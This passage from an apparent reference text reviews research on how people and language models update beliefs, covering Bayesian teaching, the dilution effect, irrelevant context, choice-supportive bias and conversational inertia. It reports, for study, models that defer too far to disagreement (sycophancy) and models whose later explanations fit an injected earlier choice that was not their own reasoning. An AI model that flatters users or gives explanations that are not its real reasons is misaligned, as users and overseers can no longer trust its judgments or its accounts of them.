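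A tester who asked the broader question in one conversation and the narrower one in another would see a 20-point rise without any new evidence. Filbry and colleagues counted any violation, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness, so the number of violations overstates their seriousness, although the examples show that some were large.

### Training a model to update

Developers can also train models to update better. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes a method called Bayesian teaching, which Linlu Qiu and colleagues, including van Steenkiste and Linzen, published in *Nature Communications* in January 2026. The researchers used a simplified flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, who then revealed which one they preferred. The flights differed in departure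 time, duration, number of stops and cost. A Bayesian assistant, which kept a probability for every possible set of preferences, picked the right flight 81% of the time by the last round.

Models without special training did much worse, and many stopped improving after the first round. People improved more than most of the models but also fell short of the Bayesian assistant. The models that stopped improving may have ignored the later choices, or each new choice may have displaced what they had learned from the earlier ones, but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these explanations.

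The researchers then trained versions of Gemma and Qwen on records of the task. One set came from an assistant that already knew the user's preferences and always chose correctly. The other came from the Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. Both sets helped, but the Bayesian assistant's records consistently helped more. Van Steenkiste and Linzen had expected this because they thought a Bayesian's best guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain. The Bayesian assistant's choices depend only on what the user has revealed. An assistant that already knows the answer chooses correctly in the first round for reasons that aren't visible in the conversation, so a model that imitates it has no evidence to learn from.

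After Bayesian teaching, the models made the same choice as the Bayesian assistant about 80% of the time. They also learned to give more weight to choices that revealed more about the user. The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and web shopping, neither of which was in the training data.

The transfer to new tasks shows that the models learned more than facts about flights, but not that they would give a complaint about a contractor its proper weight. The new tasks involved different products, but in each the model still inferred a user's tastes from a series of choices. Agreement on a choice is also weaker evidence than agreement on a probability, because a model can pick the same flight as the Bayesian assistant while assigning it far too high a probability.

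## Irrelevant information and the dilution effect

Psychologists call information nondiagnostic if it should not change a judgment. Suppose the homeowner mentions that the contractor plays the trombone, and trombonists are as common among reliable contractors as among unreliable ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the model's estimate should stay at 80%. People often make a weaker judgment when they receive nondiagnostic information together with real evidence than when they receive the evidence alone. This is called the dilution effect.

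Irrelevant information is useful for testing because the correct change is zero whatever the prior. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the evidence term in Grether's equation is zero whatever its weight. Any change must come from the constant or from a prior weight other than 1. Suppose the model hears about the trombone and lowers its estimate from 80% to 67%. The complaint would have had the same effect, so the model may be treating the trombone as negative evidence too. But if the trombone also raises an estimate of 20% to 33%, the model has halved its prior log-odds both times, which means it is losing part of its old judgment.

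### The original experiments

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect in 1981, and Zukier followed it up in 1982. As Tetlock and Boettger (1989) recount in *Accountability*, people made strong predictions about a student's grades when they knew only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they also learned details that a separate group had judged completely irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept, they moved their predictions towards the average, sometimes dramatically. Nisbett and his colleagues explained this by similarity. A student who studies 3 hours a week fits the usual picture of someone with poor grades, but he fits it less well if he also plays tennis and keeps plants.

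Tetlock and Boettger ran their own version with 160 students, half of whom had to justify their answers. Each participant predicted a student's grades and judged how likely it was that a therapy patient was a child abuser. The irrelevant details included the student's tennis habits and a back injury the patient got skiing. Students who had to justify their answers showed a stronger dilution effect, but they also responded more to additional relevant evidence. The pressure made them use more of the information without making them better at picking out the useful parts.

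### Why averaging dilutes and Bayes' rule does not

The psychologist Norman Anderson proposed that people combine pieces of information by averaging them. In his model each item has a value s, which is the judgment it would support alone, and a weight w for its importance:

judgment = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose one item supports a judgment of 0.9 and an irrelevant item supports 0.5, and both have the same weight. Averaging them gives 0.7. Under Bayes' rule, with an even prior, the first item has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the irrelevant one has a ratio of 1. The posterior odds are 9 × 1 = 9, so the right answer is still 0.9.

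| Information | Equal-weight average | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| One strong item (0.9) | 90% | 90% |
| Strong item and one irrelevant item (0.5) | 70% | 90% |
| Strong item and three irrelevant items | 60% | 90% |
| Strong item and one weak supporting item (0.6) | 75% | 93% |
| Two strong items | 90% | 99% |

The fourth row is perhaps the oddest, because someone who averages becomes less confident after receiving a weak reason to be more confident. The last row shows the opposite problem, that the effects of independent reasons don't add together. Anderson's full model reduces this problem by including the person's initial impression in the average, so a second strong item can still raise the judgment a little. People can also average each new item with their current judgment as it arrives.

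In the averaging model, an item with a weight of zero has no effect on the judgment. The model therefore explains dilution only if people give irrelevant items some weight, and psychologists disagree about why they would.

### Is dilution a mistake?

The details may not be irrelevant. If playing tennis is a sign of an ordinary student, then moving the prediction towards the average is correct. To guard against this, Tetlock and Boettger used only details that at least 80% of a test group had rated as worthless for the prediction. They also asked 40 other people whether the details pointed to an average student, and most said no. However, a detail that is uninformative alone can still change the meaning of another, and rating each detail by itself can't rule this out. For example, a demanding job is weak evidence of a student's ability, but it changes what we can infer from his studying three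 hours a week.

Another possibility is that people treat the details as relevant because someone chose to mention them, which is a sensible assumption in ordinary conversation. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, studied product descriptions and argue that this assumption accounts for part of the effect. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because *The dilution effect*, a study of how people judge witness testimony, found dilution even in a legal setting designed to minimise these conversational cues.

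The dilution effect also depends on the kind of detail. In *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members*, Fein and Hilton (1992) found that irrelevant facts about a political candidate weakened the link between people's view of the party and their intention to vote for its candidate. The link weakened more when the facts were of a type that is usually informative. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart trace the effect to how well the details fit the category. Details typical of a lazy student could strengthen a prediction of poor grades. In *The Similarity-Updating Model of Probability Judgment and Belief Revision*, Albrecht, Jenny and colleagues (2021) note that researchers have often observed this reversal, which they call the confirmation effect. Averaging in a neutral item can't produce the reversal,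 so their model starts from a judgment of similarity instead.

The original result may also be unreliable. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, gave the grade-prediction task to 796 people in a preregistered study and did not find the effect. Their sample was much larger than Tetlock and Boettger's, which had ten people in each condition.

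Urn experiments avoid the argument about hidden relevance because the contents of the urns determine how strong each draw is as evidence, but their results conflict. Troutman and Shanteau found in 1977 that uninformative samples moved people's probabilities towards 50%. LaBella and Koehler did not find dilution in 2004 when people revised their beliefs one sample at a time, since they largely ignored the neutral samples. Dilution may therefore depend on whether people judge relevant and irrelevant information together or already have a judgment when the irrelevant information arrives.

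Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2015), in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, showed people simple perceptual stimuli and asked for likelihood ratios, so they could check each judgment against the correct value. As usual, people gave weaker judgments when a neutral item accompanied the diagnostic one, but those judgments were accurate. The error occurred instead when people saw the diagnostic item alone and overestimated its strength. The researchers think people guess at the features they can't see. For example, a homeowner who has read one glowing reference might assume that the references she hasn't seen are good too, and she would have to drop that assumption when the next one turned out to be neutral. A journal version, *A dilution effect without dilution* (Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, 2020), reports the same pattern over five experiments.

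This result is a problem for anyone who measures dilution only by comparing judgments with and without the irrelevant item. If someone says 90% without it and 70% with it, the tester needs to know the correct posterior to tell which answer is wrong.

### People who return to exactly 50%

*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) reports that irrelevant details can wipe out a judgment completely. The researchers recruited 379 people at the University of Siena and asked most of them to investigate a fictional series of thefts with two suspects. In each of ten rounds, participants received a clue and then reported the probability that a particular suspect was guilty, earning more for accurate reports. They knew that a clue named the guilty suspect 45% of the time, the innocent one 30% of the time, and neither one 25% of the time. A clue that names a suspect therefore multiplies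 the odds that he is guilty by 1.5, and a clue that names neither should change nothing. For example, a suspect named in three more clues than the other is 77% likely to be guilty, both before and after an irrelevant clue.

The researchers varied what people saw in the uninformative rounds. One group read a detail of the investigation that mentioned neither suspect. A second group had the same story but saw a message saying there was no new information. A third group had no story and guessed which of two urns someone was drawing balls from, where white balls were uninformative.

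After an irrelevant clue, many people in the first group reset their belief to exactly 50%, even when it had been far from 50%. Almost nobody who got the no-information message did this. When one suspect had been named one to four times more than the other, resets were 15 to 28 percentage points more frequent with irrelevant clues than with the message. White balls also caused resets, but less strongly. Forgetting probably doesn't explain this, because the screen showed the earlier clues in every round.

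Dilution reduces the weight of the old judgment, while a reset replaces that judgment, in the sense used throughout this reference. An irrelevant clue would support 50% if it were the only one. Someone who averages it into a belief of 90% ends at 70%, and someone who starts at 77% ends at 64%, so the old judgment still affects the answer. After a reset, both people are at 50%, and the prior weight is 0.

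Group averages can hide this difference. Suppose four people in ten reset from 80% to 50% and the other six don't move. The average falls to 68%, which looks like moderate dilution even though nobody made a partial adjustment.

The resets also seem to last. Albertazzi and colleagues looked at what people in the group with irrelevant clues reported when the next clue did name a suspect. These reports were on average 19 percentage points away from a Bayesian update of the belief held before the reset, but within 4 points of an update from 50%. This fits a lasting loss of the earlier evidence, but a person who judged every clue on its own would give the same answers.

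To check for that, the researchers fitted four rules to each participant's reports. For 37% of the people who read irrelevant clues, the best fit was a rule that accumulates the informative clues and returns to 50% after an irrelevant one. The figure was 22% with the urns and 9% with the no-information message. Another 10% of those who read irrelevant clues fitted a cruder rule that replaces the judgment at every step, jumping to certainty when a clue names a suspect and to 50% when it doesn't. None of the four rules covered someone who replaces at every step but gives moderate answers, so the 37% may include a few such people.

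The payment scheme may partly explain why people reset to exactly 50%, since a report of 50% earns the same amount whoever is guilty. A cautious person who is no longer sure how to read the clues might choose it for safety. But the people who got the no-information message faced the same payments and hardly ever reset, so the irrelevant clues must have made 50% more attractive in some way that the experiment doesn't identify.

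Irrelevant information can delay a conclusion considerably. In simulations based on the estimated reset rates, someone who received irrelevant clues needed a median of 74 rounds to become 95% sure of either suspect, compared with 42 for someone who received no-information messages. Albertazzi and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately delay a conclusion using only true statements.

### What irrelevant text does to language models

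When irrelevant text changes a model's answer, the model may have moved towards 50%, been distracted into an error, or failed to find the relevant passage. These explanations are easy to confuse. Suppose only 30% of the contractors in a town are reliable, and one contractor's references raise the probability that he is reliable to 80%. The homeowner then pastes in forty pages about his trombone playing. A model that moves towards 50% will answer between 80% and 50%. A model that no longer finds the references will go back to 30%. A distracted model might mistake a bad concert review for a review of his building work, and could give almost any answer. If half the town's contractors were reliable, moving all the way to the middle and failing to find the references would both give 50%. Asking the model to quote the references would also help distinguish the explanations.

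In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how irrelevant facts affect models' accuracy. They generated school maths problems from diagrams showing how quantities depend on each other, then added between 1 and 15 facts that the solution didn't need. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43% of the time with one irrelevant fact and 19% of the time with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Accuracy on final answers fell less than accuracy on the steps. Current models are much better at mathematics, so these accuracy levels are out of date. Training on problems with many irrelevant facts made models more resistant, which suggests that the errors come partly from a learned expectation that everything in a problem is relevant. That would be close to the conversational explanation of dilution in people.

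A maths problem has one right answer, so these results don't show what happens to a model's confidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked two OpenAI models to answer questions and state their confidence. The models saw no evidence in one condition and evidence for a different question in another.

| Model and questions | Confidence: no evidence | Confidence: irrelevant evidence | Accuracy: no evidence | Accuracy: irrelevant evidence |
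|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 85.1% | 71.4% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.6% | 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5, maths | 74.0% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o, science | 92.5% | 86.1% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 91.5% | 87.8% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 92.4% | 89.0% | 24.0% | 19.5% |

Irrelevant information should leave confidence unchanged, but confidence fell in five of the six comparisons. GPT-3.5's accuracy on science and trivia fell about as much as its confidence, so its lower confidence was warranted and its main problem was distraction. GPT-4o's confidence on the same questions fell by 6 and 4 points with little loss of accuracy, which looks more like a small shift towards the middle of the scale.

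Contradictions in the evidence barely changed GPT-3.5's confidence, although text about a different question lowered it. When Kim and colleagues added negated versions of half the sentences to the correct evidence, the model's confidence on science questions was 94.5%, compared with 94.3% for the correct evidence alone.

This isn't quite a test of dilution, because the irrelevant text stood alone and had no good evidence to weaken. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, came closer. They gave more than 20 models short descriptions of two independent causes of the same effect. If a building job is late, for example, the contractor may be slow or his supplier may be on strike. Learning that there is a strike should make it less likely that he is slow, which is known as explaining away. The researchers measured it as

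P(contractor slow, given late and no strike) − P(contractor slow, given late and a strike)

This difference was about 0.1 in people and much larger in most models. Dettki and colleagues then inserted irrelevant sentences, which were either meaningless filler or from an unrelated topic, such as a line about interest rates in a story about weather. In many models the difference shrank, so the evidence about the other cause had less effect on the answer. Step-by-step reasoning largely restored the difference.

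We would expect dilution to make the difference smaller. If irrelevant text pulled answers of 90% and 30% to 80% and 40%, the difference would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. However, the descriptions gave no base rates or causal strengths, so no answer was exactly right. The difference could also shrink because models read the cluttered descriptions less accurately.

### Repeated, irrelevant and misleading findings in medical cases

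In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families on 1,050 cases taken from published medical reports. Each model received one finding at a time and chose whether to wait or submit one of ten diagnoses. At selected points, the researchers made two copies of the case and added text with no new medical information to each. They repeated a finding the model had already seen in one copy and inserted a sentence such as "The weather is sunny today" in the other.

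The model's next response differed between the two copies in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. In some of these it submitted different diagnoses, and in others it submitted one in the first copy and waited in the second. Feng and colleagues didn't compare either copy with one that had no addition, so the figures don't show which addition moved the model, or whether it moved towards the middle. Some of the difference may be general instability, since the final outcome changed in 10% to 29% of cases when the researchers changed only which letter stood for which diagnosis.

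They also inserted misleading findings into 318 cases. Unlike irrelevant details, these findings give real support to a wrong diagnosis, so a model should take them seriously at first. In one case, a man with hearing loss has a fungus ball in his middle ear. The inserted finding is a pressure test of the eardrum that points to trapped fluid. Later, a tissue sample shows fungal threads, which settles the diagnosis. After that, how strongly the pressure test pointed to fluid should make almost no difference.

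For each case, the researchers wrote a weak and a strong version of the misleading finding. When they inserted it early, the strong version raised the probability of the wrong diagnosis by 11 to 25 percentage points more than the weak version did. A gap of 4 to 13 points remained after the models had seen the whole record, including the decisive finding. When the researchers inserted the misleading finding after the decisive one, the correct diagnosis ranked first at the end of the record 4 to 18 percentage points less often with the strong version than with the weak version.

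When the models chose when to answer, the strong version lowered accuracy by 1 to 27 points. This is weaker evidence of bad updating, because a model could submit a diagnosis before the decisive finding arrived. Qwen3-8B had the smallest drop, but its accuracy was already low because it answered too early in 99% of the original cases.

Replacement would not produce the lasting gap, because a model that judged by the newest finding alone would be unaffected by the old pressure test. The gap is consistent with averaging. If the misleading finding gives the wrong diagnosis a probability of 0.8 and the decisive one gives it 0, the average is 0.4, while Bayes' rule gives 0. So an averaging model would both dilute strong evidence and fail to let a decisive finding settle a question. A model that underweights very strong evidence, as people do, would also show the gap, and the medical results don't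 distinguish these two explanations.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test of dilution would give a model the same evidence with and without irrelevant items, in a problem with a known correct answer. The tester could state that 10% of the town's contractors are reliable, supply a reference with a stated likelihood ratio, and then add one, three or nine facts that are equally common among reliable and unreliable contractors. The added facts should not change the answer. If the model instead averaged all the items with equal weights, counting each irrelevant fact as 50%, a judgment of 90% would fall to 70% with one fact, 60% with three and 54% with nine. The tester would also need cases where the correct answer is below 50%, since dilution should raise those estimates, while a bias against a trait in the added facts, such as playing the trombone, would lower them.

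The tester should present the facts with the reference in some runs and in a later message in others, because LaBella and Koehler's participants ignored neutral evidence that came in sequence. A later message saying only that there is no new information would show how much the model changes its answer just because someone asked again. To test the conversational explanation, the tester could tell the model that a computer picked the facts at random. The tester should look at the individual answers as well as their average, since an average of 70% could come from a model that answers 70% every time or from one that stays at 90% in half its runs and drops to 50% in the other half.

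## How a model's own earlier answers affect its next judgment

If the evidence behind a model's earlier answer is still in the conversation, the answer adds no information, so rereading it should not change the model's estimate. Psychologists find that people have a choice-supportive bias, meaning they become more confident in an option merely because they chose it. Researchers can see what a language model would estimate without its earlier answer by deleting that answer and asking again, but they can't make a person forget a choice.

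Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind and University College London, report such an experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. The model first answered a two-option question, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two answer letters, rescaling these so that confidence matched accuracy. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, was right about 76% of the time.

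The second prompt repeated the question and showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. It also described an adviser, another language model trained on the same data, with an accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser's answer was the model's first choice, the opposite option, or "xx", which gave no information. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could pair any advice with any accuracy. The model then gave a final answer, and they recorded its new confidence in its first choice. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

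For comparison, the researchers calculated what an ideal Bayesian observer would conclude from the model's first confidence and the adviser's accuracy. Advice that is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of the option it names. If the model is 80% confident (odds of 4:1), agreement should raise its confidence to 90% (9.3:1). Disagreement should lower it to 63% (1.7:1), so the model should still keep its answer. The ideal observer switches only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own first confidence.

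Gemma 3 12B changed 32.5% of its answers when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When advice opposed the first answer, the model changed 85% of hidden answers and 39% of visible ones. It never changed a visible answer without opposing advice. However, a model that can't see its first answer is answering again rather than revising, and some answers differ by chance.

The confidence figures are better evidence of a bias. The model's average confidence was almost exactly right when it received no advice and couldn't see its first answer, but 21 percentage points too high when it could see the answer. Double counting can't fully explain an error this large, because counting its first answer as further evidence of equal strength would raise the model's confidence by at most 15 points (from 75% to 90%).

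The model also overreacted to disagreement. When it couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it 1.1 times as much. These ratios compare changes in percentage points, so they aren't evidence weights. For example, if a model is 80% confident and receives opposing advice that is 70% accurate, its confidence should fall by 17 points, to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would leave it at 37%, which corresponds to an evidence weight of about 2.3.

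Kumaran and colleagues also found the confidence below which the model switched more often than not:

| Stated accuracy of opposing advice | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma 3 12B usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Above these levels, the model switched answers much less often. The first row is the most surprising, because the model usually gave up answers it had been 70% confident in, even though the prompt explained that advice with 50% accuracy was no better than chance.

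### Stubborn and easily moved

A visible first answer makes the model too confident, and disagreement makes it lose too much confidence. The same model can therefore seem stubborn in one conversation and easily swayed in another. The two errors can also cancel out, as the results after opposing advice show:

| Model | Switched, first answer hidden | Switched, first answer visible | Error in confidence, hidden | Error in confidence, visible |
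|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 39% | −30 points | +9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 39% | −34 points | +1 point |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% | −31 points | −25 points |
| o1-preview | 82% | 36% | not available | not available |

In an ordinary conversation, the model can see its earlier answer. A tester who looked only at such conversations could conclude that Gemma 3 27B weighs opposing advice almost perfectly, even though it has two large biases in opposite directions. The contrast between keeping an answer and giving it up was clearest in GPT-4o, which changed fewer than 1% of its visible answers without advice but 84% when the adviser disagreed.

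This pattern looks more like overreaction than replacement. A model that replaced its judgment would follow the adviser no matter how confident the model had been, so there would be no threshold. The thresholds alone don't prove that the prior kept its full weight, because halving the prior's weight would move them as much as doubling the evidence's weight. But supporting advice raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence by about the right amount, and without advice its confidence stayed correct. A model that gave its prior half the weight would have done worse in both cases.

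A large evidence weight can't be the whole explanation either, because worthless advice would have no effect however large the weight. The model seems to have reacted partly to the disagreement itself, regardless of the adviser's accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential, as in sycophancy, but deference alone wouldn't explain why a model keeps its earlier answer when that answer is visible.

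In the hidden-answer condition, the question was still in the prompt and the model could work out its judgment again, so the condition doesn't test memory. The questions were also simple, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. However, the two biases extend beyond geography. A statistical model of the biases, fitted to Gemma 3 12B's answers to four-option factual questions, also predicted Gemma's behaviour on maths questions.

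### Why the model favours its own answer

Kumaran and colleagues found that the model still checks the question rather than just copying the answer it sees. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and in some runs replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed 75% of these wrong answers but only 9% of its own correct ones.

The bias could also arise because text in the conversation outweighs knowledge from training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was in the conversation too. The bias remained, and 17% of visible answers changed, compared with 33% of hidden ones.

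The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. The model then changed its answer 33% of the time when the first answer was visible and 31% of the time when it was hidden. The evidence justifies nearly the opposite pattern, because another model's answer is new evidence, even if that model's accuracy is unknown, while the model's own answer only repeats a judgment it can make again.

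*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* also reports the bias, from tests of 19 models on tasks adapted from studies of people. It found that models may credit their first choices with good qualities or rate them more highly.

A choice-supportive bias differs from confirmation bias, which is a preference for evidence that agrees with what one already thinks. Kumaran and colleagues found no sign that their models gave supporting advice too much weight, although confidence in visible answers was often too close to 100% to test this. But their models could not choose which evidence they received. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), eleven models tried to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and learning whether they fit. The models often proposed sequences that their current guess predicted would fit, instead of ones that could prove it wrong.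 When instructed to counter this habit, they discovered 56% of the rules, up from 42%. A model could therefore weigh each result correctly and still keep a wrong answer because it rarely looks for evidence against it.

### When an earlier answer is evidence

An earlier answer is legitimate evidence when it reflects information the model can no longer see. Suppose the homeowner's model started from even odds that the contractor was reliable. It then read a reference and the notes of a phone call, each twice as likely if the contractor was reliable as if he was not, and put the probability that he was reliable at 80%. The system then deleted the notes to save space, and the complaint arrived, with a likelihood ratio of 1/2.

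| How the model treats its earlier 80% | Calculation of the odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| As a summary of both documents | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 67% |
| As worthless, so it uses only what it can see | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | 50% |
| As new evidence on top of the reference | 2 × 4 × 1/2 = 4 | 80% |

Only the first treatment is correct. A model that ignores its earlier answer loses the evidence from the phone call, and a model that treats the answer as evidence separate from the reference counts the reference twice. To avoid both errors, a model has to know what the 80% was based on, which it can't tell from a bare number in a transcript.

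The same problem arises when the system drops the reasoning behind a model's earlier answer. If the model reasoned at length before answering 80%, that answer may reflect a better analysis than a quick second look would produce. Asking the model why it said 80% won't reliably recover the analysis, because an explanation can fit an earlier answer perfectly without being the reason for it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which models had to choose secretly among ten numbered options. When the conversation stated which option the model had chosen, the model gave that option about 99.9% of its answer probability. When the researchers let a choice arise at random and put it into the conversation, the models' later explanations followed that choice.

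An earlier estimate can also serve as a second reading of the same evidence. Suppose the model rereads the references and now estimates 70%. If its readings vary by chance, the best estimate lies between 70% and the earlier 80%, and averaging the log-odds gives 75%. Adding the log-odds would give 90%, which would be correct only if the two estimates came from independent evidence. If the 80% followed long reasoning and the 70% was a quick impression, the average should be closer to 80%.

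None of this justifies the bias that Kumaran and colleagues measured, because their model gave its first answer without writing any reasoning and could still see the question. They suggest that models use a visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence behind it. That could be sensible when much of the evidence is no longer in the conversation, but harmful when all of it is still there.

### The effect of earlier verdicts on other items

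Earlier answers can affect a judgment even when they are about something else. Companies often have a model judge many items in one conversation to save money. In *AMEL* ("accumulated message effect on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) used about 84,000 calls to test how this affects 12 models.

The models gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 test items appeared alone in a fresh context and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with verdicts. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split. Temkit ran every combination ten times and compared the share of each verdict with its share in a fresh context.

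Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points and describes it as a pull towards the verdict that dominated the history. The published scores don't support that description. A positive score means a move towards the dominant verdict, but the average score after mostly "no" verdicts was negative. Expressed as changes in the probability of "yes", the results are:

| Earlier verdicts | All items | Ambiguous items |
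|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | +11 points | +21 points |
| Half and half | +10 points | +16 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +5 points | +4 points |

The figures for ambiguous items come from Temkit's regression. Every kind of history made "yes" more likely, and a history of "no" had the largest effect. The five-point average understates the change because moves towards "yes" count as negative after some histories and positive after others.

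A contrast effect would explain why "no" histories had the largest effect. After a run of threats and hate speech, a merely rude comment may look acceptable. In one example, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard" in all ten fresh contexts. After ten mostly negative verdicts, it approved the same comment all ten times.

The histories presented the earlier verdicts as the model's own, so they gave it no information about which standard the user wanted. If they had, some of this effect could have been reasonable, because "appropriate" means different things on different forums.

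The shift was larger where the model was unsure. On Temkit's score, it averaged 14 points for items where the model's answers in fresh contexts were most evenly split, and 4 points where they were unanimous. Overall, the most common verdict changed in 15% of the comparisons, although some verdicts would also differ between two fresh contexts.

Fifty earlier verdicts had no more effect than five. If the models were treating each verdict as a new piece of evidence, fifty should have moved them much further. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that models' drift from a user's goal levelled off in a similar way, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. But Temkit has no results for fewer than five turns, and a closer look at Llama 3.2 3B's probabilities showed a larger shift after fifty turns than after five.

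Temkit also tested conversations of fifty verdicts in which 45 were balanced and five were mostly negative. Judgments shifted by 36 to 39 points whether the five came at the start, came at the end, or were spread throughout. But fifty balanced verdicts alone produced shifts of 30 and 45 points in the same two small models on the same code items, so we can't tell from this experiment whether position matters. When Temkit replaced the verdicts with fifty factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France, the shifts fell to 5 and 18 points. Most of the effect therefore comes from having judged similar items, not from the length of the conversation.

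The simplest remedy is to judge each item in a fresh context. This takes more compute because the system can't reuse earlier processing, so Temkit suggests prioritizing fresh contexts for items the model is unsure about and mixing good and bad items among the rest.

Temkit wrote the histories in the main experiment and used correct verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how a model responds to its own mistakes. In a smaller test, three models built up their own histories. Their verdicts moved towards "no" when the items ran from good to bad, but correct verdicts would have done the same. About 7% of responses in the main experiment contained no clear verdict, and the overall effect nearly disappears under the least favourable assumption about them.

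### Conversational inertia

A model can also repeat the form of its earlier replies without holding any view about them. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this conversational inertia. Models learn to continue a pattern from examples in their prompt, and an agent's past actions look like such examples. As the model writes each word of a reply, it attends especially to words at about the same position in its earlier replies. In the small models the researchers measured, attention to earlier replies grew as the conversation lengthened, while attention to new input stayed about the same.

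Wan and colleagues compared ways of shortening the history in eight tasks, including mazes, web shopping and games. One method kept only the last six rounds, and another let the history grow to twelve rounds and then cleared all but the latest.

| Model | Average score, full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
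| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Clearing the history removes old observations along with old replies, so these scores don't isolate the effect of imitation. The researchers also trained models to imitate their earlier replies less. For the same situation, they generated one action from a long history and one from a short history, then trained the model to prefer the one from the short history. Combined with periodic clearing, this training raised Qwen3-8B's score to 72.5.

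Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured whether a behaviour in one turn predicts the same behaviour in the next. They added the chance that a behaviour continues to the chance that its absence continues. The sum would be 1 if each turn were independent of the last. It averaged 1.31 over three open-weight models, and was highest for refusing requests and lowest for false statements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely similar patterns.

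However, the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, and a model may refuse two similar requests even in separate conversations. The effect weakened when they shuffled the questions. That could be because related history influences the model more, or because the model treats similar questions similarly regardless of history.

### What a fresh context can lose

Deleting a model's earlier replies can remove useful work as well as bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* with five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. When the models received a task's instructions in pieces over several turns instead of all at once, scores fell by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5 and 22 for Qwen3-14B.

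The researchers then kept the users' messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering a small part of the loss, but there were large changes in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit fixed 51% of the failures and turned 15% of the successes into failures. It raised scores by 22 points on function-calling tasks and lowered them by 13 points on coding tasks, perhaps because an earlier draft of the code is worth keeping.

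A second attempt can succeed by chance, so Li and colleagues also had Qwen3-14B answer again with its old replies intact. In 40 selected conversations, replacing the replies raised the score by 36 points more than answering again with the old ones. They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where giving the instructions piecemeal had led to a worse result. On average, 32% of the replacements in a conversation helped, 58% made no difference and 11% did harm. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation poorly predicted the effect of replacing it.

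*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations and found that replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often matched or beat keeping the full history, according to another model that judged the responses. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method of plotting data and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that caused a bug when it could see its old code, but wrote the new version correctly when it couldn't. In another case, a user complained that "the second one" of several references didn't work, and the model needed its earlier reply to know which reference the user meant.

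A summary is less likely to help when the earlier reply was a judgment. A one-sentence summary about the contractor would probably keep the 80% and drop the reasons for it. The model would still see its earlier answer but would be less able to tell which evidence that answer already included.

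## Telling a response to evidence from deference to a user's opinion

A user's disagreement is evidence if the user is right more often than chance, so a model that moves towards the user's view may be updating correctly. The model is sycophantic only if it moves further than that evidence justifies.

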